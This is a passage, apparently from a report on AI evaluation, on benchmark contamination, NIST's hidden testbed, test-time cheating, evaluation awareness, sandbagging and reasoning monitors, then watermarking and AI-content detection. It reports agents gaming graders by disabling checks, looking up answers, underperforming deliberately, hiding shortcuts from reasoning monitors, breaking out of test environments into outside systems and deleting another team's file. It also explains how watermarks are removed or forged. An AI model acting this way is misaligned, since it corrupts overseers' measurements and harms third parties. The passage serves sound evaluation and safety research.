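The most direct way to estimate the effect of contamination is to write new items. Suppose Rook gets 75% on the 300 published cases and 66% on 300 new ones. The new cases may be harder, so the evaluator also gives both sets to the advisers, who get 82% and 79%. Three of the nine points Rook lost then reflect difficulty, which leaves six for contamination. But Rook's drop has a margin of error of about 7 points, before counting any error in the advisers' scores, so 600 cases are too few to tell whether contamination raised Rook's score. The new cases also cost as much to write as the old ones, and they stop being fresh once they are on the web.

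Rewriting old items is cheaper. The evaluator changes the names and incomes in each case and recalculates the tax. If Rook's score falls, Rook may have memorised the old answers, or it may just be sensitive to wording, as Finch was. If Rook learned how to solve a particular case from a forum thread, it will probably solve the rewritten version too, so this method can miss contamination.

Membership tests look for signs that a model was trained on the test's text. For example, the evaluator can measure the probability the model assigns to the 300 cases in their published order, then in 99 random orders. If the published order has no logic to it, a model that never saw the list has a 1% chance of giving that order the highest probability of the 100. The test requires the model's word probabilities, which some companies don't disclose, and it would miss a translated copy. A positive result shows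 that the model saw the text, but not how much this raised its score.

Bean and colleagues noted in their review that models score lower on new GSM8K problems. This suggests that contamination inflates scores in practice. The amount of inflation depends on the benchmark and the developer's training data, so readers can't subtract a standard amount from every published score.

### NIST's hidden test data

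Evaluators can avoid much of this by never publishing the test items. NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to do this as a neutral third party. In this sequestered testbed, NIST keeps the test data to itself and runs volunteers' models on it.

The NIST (2026) road map describes two ways to take part. A data provider contributes an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it, then learns how well leading models do. A hospital, for instance, could find out which model reads its scans best without publishing the scans or building its own test. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

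NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, with no fixed dates. It will first accept a handful of outside tests and models to work out its procedures, then widen the variety of tasks, then add more tests and models, and finally keep expanding as needs change. It hopes to reach hundreds of fully automated tests, with a public leaderboard that gives each model's name, scores and uncertainty. The pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations join.

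The programme started with three image tests. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists results for one model, identified only as "Example Model 1". Lower numbers are better on all three tests.

| Task | Trials in the test | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from a diagram whether a device contains one quantum dot, two or none (quantum dots are tiny structures that can trap single electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
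| Judge whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Judge whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

The genetics result is odd because the example model did worse than a program that always answers "correct". The average error rate gives equal weight to the share of correct lists that a model rejects and the share of incorrect lists that it accepts. The program's rates would be 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

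An outsider can't tell whether the model is bad at the task, the instructions confused it, or the answer key contains mistakes like those in the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With a public benchmark, anyone could check the items. Here the public can read the test plan and the metric, but has to trust NIST and the data provider that the answers are right, that the items represent the real task, and that none of them leaked earlier. As a partial remedy for private tests, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and describing how the evaluator ran and reviewed the rest, though the released items would then no longer be secret.

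Keeping test data hidden doesn't make a result more general, either. NIST warns against expecting performance on new tasks to be similar to performance on the present ones.

### Cheating during the test

An agent can also find the answers while the test is running. This can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model, so clean training data doesn't prevent it. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment in which the testing company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, and the models' performance fell by about 15%.

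In December 2025, NIST published the results of CAISI's search through its old test logs. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. The agent need not break a stated rule or intend to deceive anyone. One type of cheating is solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that reveals the solution. The other is grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

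CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that three AI models read each transcript along with the intended solution and rated, from 1 to 10, how confident they were that the agent had cheated. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful case.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs in which cheating succeeded |
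|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the web for the hidden text or a walkthrough | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up a newer version in which somebody had already fixed the fault | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check in the code so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (exploiting a known weakness) | Crashed the server by flooding it with data, without using the weakness | 4.8% |

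These rates are lower limits, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. The rate on CVE-Bench was high partly because several models found the same loopholes in a few of its 15 tasks. On most benchmarks, failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All the models tried to guess the hidden text on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

The effect can be much larger for a newer model on longer tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

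| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of at least 24, which equals more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

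The UK's AISI reported in July, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it. The share of hacking tests with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to a Chinese news report by 茄子, *最新安全评估报告* (2026). In one task, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. Cheating can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

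It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter a lot. Results published in December by the security company Gray Swan fit AISI's view better. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan's rates are not comparable with CAISI's, which cover only successful cheating and come from different tasks.

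Closing the loopholes by restricting internet access also restricts legitimate work. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it allows agents only to install software packages and visit approved websites. Most of the internet use it saw was legitimate, such as installing packages or reading documentation, so an offline agent may do worse than it would in a real job. Clarifying the rules has fewer drawbacks. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade looking up further information about the weakness, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new instructions permit that download and explain that crashing the server by means other than the weakness counts as failure.

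Graders can also include checks that the agent can't see. If Magpie wrote the right penalties for ten known dates directly into the program, a hidden test on an eleventh date would expose it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately adds detectable shortcuts to command-line tasks, so that software can count how often agents take them without relying on a person's or an AI model's judgement. This reliably measures cheating through the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

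Somebody therefore still has to review the transcripts. AISI does this by hand for its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated them. It also warns that the extra work delays results and that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Clues might include an invented company name, an unusually tidy set of files, or a password left in plain view. METR noted "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment.

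Evaluators can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. This gives a lower limit on how often the model suspects a test, because it can respond to a clue without mentioning it. Evaluators can also ask the model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. A model that labels 90% of tests as tests shows little ability to distinguish them if it also labels 80% of real conversations as tests. Awareness rates therefore mean little without the false alarm rate, and they also depend on how artificial the scenarios are.

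Neither method shows whether awareness changes behaviour. The evaluator can test this by preparing two versions of each task, one with obvious clues that it is a test and one without, and assigning them at random. If Magpie breaks a rule in 4% of runs with clues and 10% without, the clues probably made it behave better.

The dispute is about how much this matters. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in real use, then

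rate in real use = (rate in the test) / (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, breaking rules in 2% of all test runs implies that it would break them in 10% of real jobs. That would be bad enough to invalidate a safety test. But a model may misbehave even in tests it recognises. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated a great deal despite its awareness of being tested. METR found this somewhat reassuring because, if OpenAI's monitoring and the outside tests caught open misbehaviour, they would probably catch worse tendencies too.

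METR adds that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's test could mean that OpenAI trained it better, that it recognises tests more often, or both. Comparing its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use would help distinguish these explanations. METR says that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

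A model's attempts to adapt to a test may also fail. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out the purpose of a test by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. It was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples examined, so its strategies were ineffective. Such errors make successful manipulation less likely, but a model that adapts to the wrong purpose may still produce a misleading score.

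Evaluators usually respond by making tests more realistic, for example by using tasks from real logs or a staging copy of a working system. The logs may contain private data, and realistic systems take longer to build and isolate. Realism also has a limit, because a test that an agent had no way to recognize would be hard to distinguish from letting the agent act freely on real systems.

Awareness of being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability. It doesn't help Rook calculate tax, though it could let a model deliberately underperform.

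### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. A developer might also want a low score if a high one would lead to restrictions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a falsely low score would be especially dangerous.

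Evaluators can detect crude sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers. The chance of getting 12 or fewer by guessing is about one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the model knows some of the answers and is avoiding them, though a faulty answer key could have the same effect. Evaluators can also check whether a model fails easy questions while solving hard ones, or compare its scores under instructions that attach different consequences to doing well.

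A model that lowered its score moderately and consistently would be much harder to catch, since its results would look like those of a weaker model. Fine-tuning may recover the hidden ability, but outside evaluators often lack the access it requires. Evaluators can also compare the score with other evidence. When cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon unreliable, METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This kind of comparison can reveal a large discrepancy, but it can't rule out a small one or a hidden ability that no other test covers.

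### When training spoils the measure

Since behaviour can mislead, evaluators also read the reasoning that a model writes while it works, though this is an imperfect source. AISI found that models often cheated without writing anything about it. Sometimes their reasoning discussed whether an action was cheating, and they then went ahead. When AISI asked them afterwards, their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

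Training can make this source less reliable. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a monitor that counted them would have shown a large improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

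If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start of training would have become 126 by the end. The number that the model did not mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46. The penalty made the model's reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour.

In a comparable run without this pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the change. The evidence is still limited because Google analysed an existing small run rather than designing an experiment to test this, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

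This is an example of Goodhart's law. Written reasoning was useful for finding shortcuts because the model had no incentive to leave them out. The penalty created that incentive, because the model could reduce it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Contamination spoils a benchmark in a similar way, since training on the test items raises the score whether or not it improves the skill being measured.

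*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. METR likewise credits OpenAI for not training against written reasoning. The drawback is that developers have to leave some objectionable reasoning alone and find other ways to correct the behaviour it reveals.

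## Marking AI-generated content at its source

Testers can check an authentication tool against pictures of known origin, but authentication often answers a narrower question than the one people have. A carpenter might claim tax relief for a flooded workshop and send the tax office a photo of it and a letter from a neighbour. Authentication may establish who signed the photo file, which camera or program made it, and whether anybody has changed it since, but not whether the claim is true. A genuine, unaltered photo might show somebody else's workshop, and the neighbour may have used an AI model to translate an honest letter.

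NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) divides the technical methods into two families. The first records where content came from, either in metadata (descriptive information stored with a file) or in a watermark (a signal in the content itself). The second detects AI-generated content by reading such marks or, where there are none, by examining the content. In November 2024, NIST thought most of these methods might be years from widespread use on mobile devices. The European Union, California and China have since made marking a legal requirement. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI and Meta now put both a signed record and a hidden watermark in their images.

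### How a signed record works

The main standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group led by industry. If the carpenter's camera follows the standard, it does four things when it takes the photo:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the photo, such as the time and the model of camera.
2. It adds a hash of the image, a short code calculated from the image data. Almost any change to the image would produce a different hash.
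3. It lists all of this in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. It bundles the assertions, the claim and the signature into what C2PA calls a manifest, and stores the manifest in the file.

The tax office's software then works through the checks in C2PA's specification. It finds the latest manifest and its claim, and checks the signature with the public key that matches the private key. It also checks the time stamp and whether anyone has revoked the signer's certificate. It then checks the assertions and the records of any earlier files that went into the image. Finally, it recalculates the hash from the image. If somebody has painted water onto a dry floor, the new hash won't match the signed one. The forger can't replace the old hash without invalidating the signature, and making a new signature requires the private key.

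The certificate identifies the owner of the key. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, the kind that secure websites use. One authority vouches for the camera maker, a higher authority vouches for that one, and the chain ends with an authority that the software already trusts. This resembles the chain of calibrations that links a kitchen weight to the kilogram, except that each calibration has a stated uncertainty. The certificates establish only the signer's identity and give no estimate of how often the signer's statements are wrong.

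The record may also leave out detail. C2PA recommends making a manifest only at significant events, such as taking a picture or exporting it from an editing program, because signing takes time and extra manifests make checking harder. Someone who crops, brightens and retouches a photo before exporting it may therefore create a single manifest for all three changes.

### Missing records and dishonest signers

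Metadata is easy to lose. NIST notes that social media platforms often strip it from shared files, sometimes to protect users' privacy. A screenshot doesn't preserve it either. The carpenter's photo would then look like any other file without a record, so a missing record is not evidence that a picture is AI-made or that someone has tampered with it.

The tax office may be able to recover the record if someone kept a copy in a database. It could search the database using a perceptual hash, which stays similar when someone compresses or crops a picture, or an identifier hidden in the image as a watermark. Both methods can produce errors, so anyone who relies on them should know their error rates.

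A dishonest signer is a harder problem, because a record can mislead even when the cryptography works. A valid signature shows that the key holder vouched for the record's statements, not that they are true. NIST gives the example of a camera that signs a photo after its built-in AI has altered it. A camera would also produce a valid record for a photo of a screen showing an AI-made picture. An authority can revoke a dishonest signer's certificate, but only after someone detects the cheating.

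When NIST wrote its overview, the main evaluation of the standard was C2PA's own study of possible harms. NIST suggested further threat evaluations and red teaming. The chance of a mathematical error in checking a signature is negligible. The tax office most needs to know how often signers make false statements, and that rate is unknown.

### Counting green words

The neighbour's letter is plain text, so it can't carry metadata when someone copies and pastes it. A text watermark stays with the copied text because it is encoded in the choice of words.

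A language model writes one token at a time, usually choosing at random among several plausible ones. In the green-list method, software uses the preceding word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. Suppose a model writing a letter has reached "the floor was still", and the next word would be "wet" with a probability of 60% or "damp" with a probability of 40%. If only "damp" is green and the software triples the weight of green words, the probability of "damp" rises to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67%. The lists change with the preceding word, so the letter doesn't show an overall preference for "damp".

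A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. It then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of words, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should have about γT green words. The top of the fraction is the surplus, and the bottom is how much the number of green words typically varies by chance.

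If γ is 0.5 and 130 of the letter's 200 words are green,

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would contain so many green words by chance. A 20-word note with 13 green words has the same 65% share, but its z-score is about 1.3. About one in eight unmarked notes of that length would score at least that high.

The detection rate therefore depends heavily on text length. The table assumes that 65% of the words in marked text are green on average, and that the detector reports a watermark only if z is at least 4. That threshold gives a false positive rate of about one in 30,000.

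| Length of marked text | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50 words | 2% |
| 100 words | 17% |
| 200 words | 59% |
| 400 words | 98% |

The formula also assumes that the words are independent draws, but repeated phrases are not. If a letter repeats "the flooded workshop" eight times, the green lists are the same each time, just as Heron tended to get all ten wordings of a request right or wrong together. The detector should count each repeated word pair only once. Otherwise it will wrongly flag more human texts than expected from z.

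### SynthID-Text and its live trial

The green-list method changes the model's word probabilities, which could make its writing slightly worse. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of it in which a secret key and the few preceding words replace the random number generator that would normally choose between plausible words.

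SynthID-Text makes this choice with a tournament. In a one-round version, the software draws two candidates using the model's normal probabilities. It draws "wet" twice 36% of the time, "damp" twice 16% of the time, and one of each 48% of the time. It then uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The word with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. Across many contexts, each word wins half of the mixed contests, so "wet" still appears 36% + 24% = 60% of the time. But the winning words score 0.62 on average, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text, and a detector with the key can measure the difference. The real system uses more rounds, which strengthen the signal.

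The watermark cannot be added where only one word will do. Anthropic's example is the word "Mathematica" in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Factual passages and code therefore carry less of a watermark than other text. If someone asks a model only to correct a letter's grammar, the model may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

To test the effect on quality, Google DeepMind used the watermarked model for some of the traffic to its Gemini assistant. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from those for the unmarked model. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. The live trial is good evidence about ordinary conversations because the users were real and had no reason to look for a watermark. It is weaker evidence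 about flaws that a quick rating may miss, such as slight repetition in a long report.

A positive test for Claude's mark means that Claude was probably involved in writing the text. A letter would test positive whether Claude invented or translated it. A negative result could mean that a person or another company's model wrote the letter, or that somebody rewrote Claude's text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that mark their text, and says that six of the older ones may not do so reliably when a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature.

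### Watermarks in images

Images have much more room for a watermark than text does. A 12-megapixel photo contains 36 million colour values, and small changes to many of them are invisible, while changing one word in a letter can alter its meaning.

The simplest image watermarks overwrite the least important part of selected pixel values, and ordinary compression can erase them. Other methods adjust the balance of coarse and fine patterns across the picture, or put a pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model (a common kind of image generator) starts. Still others train one AI system to embed a watermark and another to find it. NIST puts Google's SynthID for images in this last group, so it works differently from SynthID-Text.

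Image watermarks can also carry information, such as an identifier that links to a provenance record. Repeating the information helps it survive editing, but a longer message can be repeated fewer times. For example, suppose a watermark has room for 960 bits and editing flips 20% of them at random. A 64-bit identifier fits 15 times, and a majority vote on each bit recovers all 64 correctly about 76% of the time. A 16-bit identifier fits 60 times and almost always survives, but only 65,536 different identifiers are possible. More efficient error-correcting codes reduce this tradeoff but don't eliminate it.

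### What a watermark test should measure

A test of a watermark has to measure at least five things:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Run the detector on human work and on output from other companies' models |
| Detection rate by length | Run it on marked content of many lengths and kinds |
| Loss of quality | Randomly assign users to marked or unmarked output and compare their ratings |
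| Survival of ordinary editing | Repeat the detection test after compression, cropping, rewording or translation |
| Resistance to forgery | Ask skilled attackers to produce content that the detector wrongly accepts |

Confirming a low false positive rate requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester must check about 30,000 unmarked items and get no false positives. The probability that a flagged item is AI-made also depends on how much of the checked content is AI-made.

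Using many detectors raises the number of false alarms. Each company's watermark usually needs its own detector, and a text run through ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing a watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency across platforms.

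Editing weakens a green-list watermark quickly because replacing a word also changes the green list for the next word. In the example above, if the neighbour replaces a random tenth of the words in a marked 400-word letter, the detection rate falls from 98% to about 83%. Replacing a random quarter lowers it to about 28%.

NIST cites research in which paraphrasing reduced watermark detection greatly in short texts but only slightly in texts of more than about 400 words. In another experiment, repeated paraphrasing of texts of about 225 words cut the detection rate to 20%. Researchers have found that most kinds of image watermark are vulnerable to deliberate removal, in some cases even by attackers who didn't know how the watermark worked. Early work on audio found that watermarks were robust to the distortions their developers had trained them on but much less robust to others.

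These experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how well the watermarks of 2026 hold up. InfoQ reports that within hours of a rollout, programmers released open-source tools for removing the watermarks. This shows demand for removal, but not how often the tools work.

A forged mark could discredit honest work or make a company seem responsible for something its model never produced. In research that NIST cites, attackers learned enough about some text watermarks to produce text that detectors accepted 80% of the time. Forged image watermarks reduced detectors' performance by around 5–20%, depending on the method. An attacker can also change a few important words in a watermarked letter. If the watermark survives editing, the altered letter will still appear to come from the model. A signed record has the opposite weakness, since even a harmless change to the content breaks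 the match with the hash. This is a good reason to use both where the format allows it.

If anyone can run the detector without limit, attackers can keep altering a text until the watermark disappears. But if the company keeps the detector private, the tax office has to ask the company for access and trust its answer. Anthropic currently offers its text detector to eligible groups, such as regulators, the media and researchers, while anyone can use its tool for checking signed files.

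### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarking is impossible. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. Their argument makes two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still good.
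- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long enough series of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

If an attacker keeps altering a watermarked letter and rejects every change that makes it worse, the result is eventually close to a random choice from all the good letters on that subject. The detector can't label most good letters as watermarked, because it would then mislabel many written by humans. It will therefore probably find no watermark in the altered letter. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

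The second assumption can fail when there are few good answers, as with a short piece of code, but such content is hard to watermark anyway. The first assumption becomes easier to meet as models get better at judging text. The effort and computing power needed may matter more in practice, since removing a watermark this way can take a long series of changes. NIST regards it as an open question how much they would deter malicious users. Anyone who can edit the code that runs a model can usually switch its watermark off instead.

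The usual defence of imperfect watermarks is that they still help because most people don't try to remove them. Suppose that 90% of AI-made pictures are posted by people who leave the watermark alone, and that it survives in 95% of those pictures. A platform could then label 85.5% of all AI-made pictures, even if everyone else removed the watermark. That would be useful for labelling everyday posts, but it would help the tax office less, because someone who invents a flood has a good reason to remove the watermark.

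A faint watermark can become detectable with more text. If rewriting lowers the share of green words to 52%, a single 400-word letter has a z-score of only 0.8. A hundred such letters from the same source, totalling 40,000 words, have a combined z-score of 8. This calculation requires the letters to carry the same watermark and be reasonably independent, and an investigator must first suspect that they belong together. It could help expose an organised campaign of false claims, but not one person who sent a single letter.

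### What the law requires

None of the three sets of rules below states a maximum error rate.

| Place | In force since | Content | Standard for the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Text, images, audio and video | Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible |
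| China | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Labels in the prescribed form |

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

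The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives companies a voluntary way to meet the duty. Companies that sign generally have to mark images, audio, video and documents in two ways, with signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva told Euractiv that watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts. It gives the 200-token threshold as roughly 150 words. A watermark like the one in the table above would often go undetected at that length. The Code acknowledges that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable and lets companies limit access to their detectors to verified experts.

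The Code is more specific about testing than about results. Companies must measure error rates on marked and unmarked content of varied length and subject, preferably with data they did not use in development. They must also test the effects of ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing and translation, and of deliberate removal and forgery. But they may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, so one company's "low error rate" may not be comparable with another's. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service.

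The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation where feasible, and the provider's tool must be able to detect it. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. Large online platforms must start checking for provenance data in 2027 and may not knowingly strip it where they can avoid doing so. Makers of cameras and phones have similar marking duties for new devices from 2028.

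Those duties may change. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reported in August that state senators were considering SB 1000, a bill that would remove the million-user threshold and the visible option. The law firm advised companies to check the bill's status before relying on the current rules.

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require visible labels in specified cases and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. It is easier for an inspector to check that a label is present and correctly formatted than to check that it is "robust", but a metadata label is lost when somebody takes a screenshot.

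A numerical standard would need a shared test, and such tests have been slow to arrive. In the United States, Congress authorised a competition for AI detection and watermarking in its defence act for 2024, but provided no prize money. In January 2025, *Fighting Fakes and Liars' Dividends* (Cooke, 2025) reported that the competition had not yet taken place. Regulators could start with a modest rule, such as requiring detection of 95% of marked 400-word texts, both before and after a published set of ordinary edits, with at most one false positive in 10,000. The green-list watermark in the example would pass before editing but fail after one word in ten was replaced.

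## Detecting unmarked AI content and measuring the detectors

If a tax office receives a letter and a photo with no watermark, a detector has to judge from the wording whether a person or a model wrote the letter, and from the image whether a camera took the photo.

### What detectors look for

Many text detectors measure how predictable the writing is. They run the text through a language model and record the probability of each word given the words before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If four words have probabilities of 50%, 50%, 25% and 25%, the perplexity is 2.8, the same as if each word had been one of 2.8 equally likely options. If the last word were instead a dialect term with a probability of 1%, the perplexity would be 6.3.

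Language models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity is some evidence that a model wrote the text. But *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that people write predictable prose too, for example in technical fields or in a second language.

DetectGPT, a method from 2023, compares a text with many slightly altered versions of it. Almost any small change to text from a model tends to make it less probable under that model. Methods like this need no training examples. However, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that they work best with access to the model that wrote the text. Someone checking a text may not know which model that was.

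Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. OpenAI trained one on human writing and text from GPT-2, its 2019 model. These detectors need retraining whenever a new model comes out. A company could instead store everything its model writes and search for close matches to a given text, but that would mean keeping its users' conversations.

Detectors for images, audio and video look for physical traces. A camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern that a generated picture lacks, and some image generators leave regular patterns when they enlarge a small image. Shadows and reflections in a generated picture may be inconsistent. Synthetic speech may lack natural breathing or the echo of a room, and in a fake video the lips may not match the sound, or a face may change slightly from frame to frame. Compression can erase the fainter traces, and new generators may not leave the same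 traces as older ones. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, warn that detectors are often tied to particular generators and may do badly on unfamiliar ones.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each item a score, and the user chooses a cutoff and flags items that score above it. Suppose a detector gives five AI-written letters scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and gives five human-written letters scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

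| Cutoff | AI letters flagged (true positives) | Human letters flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. The area under it, called AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen AI letter scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Here that happens in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

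The AUC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a cutoff, but anyone who uses the detector has to pick one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that paraphrasing raised the AUC of five out of nine text detectors, yet those five caught fewer AI texts at a fixed cutoff. For example, the AUC of Binoculars rose by 0.081 while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Buyers should therefore ask for the detection rate at a false positive rate low enough for their purpose.

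The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether texts scored 0.8, for example, turn out to be AI-written about 80% of the time. Dividing all ten scores by 10 would leave the AUC at 0.88, but a cutoff of 0.5 would then flag nothing. The Brier score would change, because it is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the truth (1 for AI text, 0 for human text). On the five AI letters, it would rise from 0.14 to 0.86. A Brier score above 0.25 is worse than the detector would get by giving every text a 0.5.

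### From error rates to accusations

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 500 (5%), using a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It would flag 475 AI essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so 83% of the flags would be right and 95 students would be falsely accused. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about ten students would be falsely accused, and 98% of the flags would be right.

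The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common AI essays are, which is not a property of the detector. In the table, the detection rate is fixed at 95%.

| Share of essays written by AI | Flags that are right, 5% false positives | Flags that are right, 1% | Flags that are right, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

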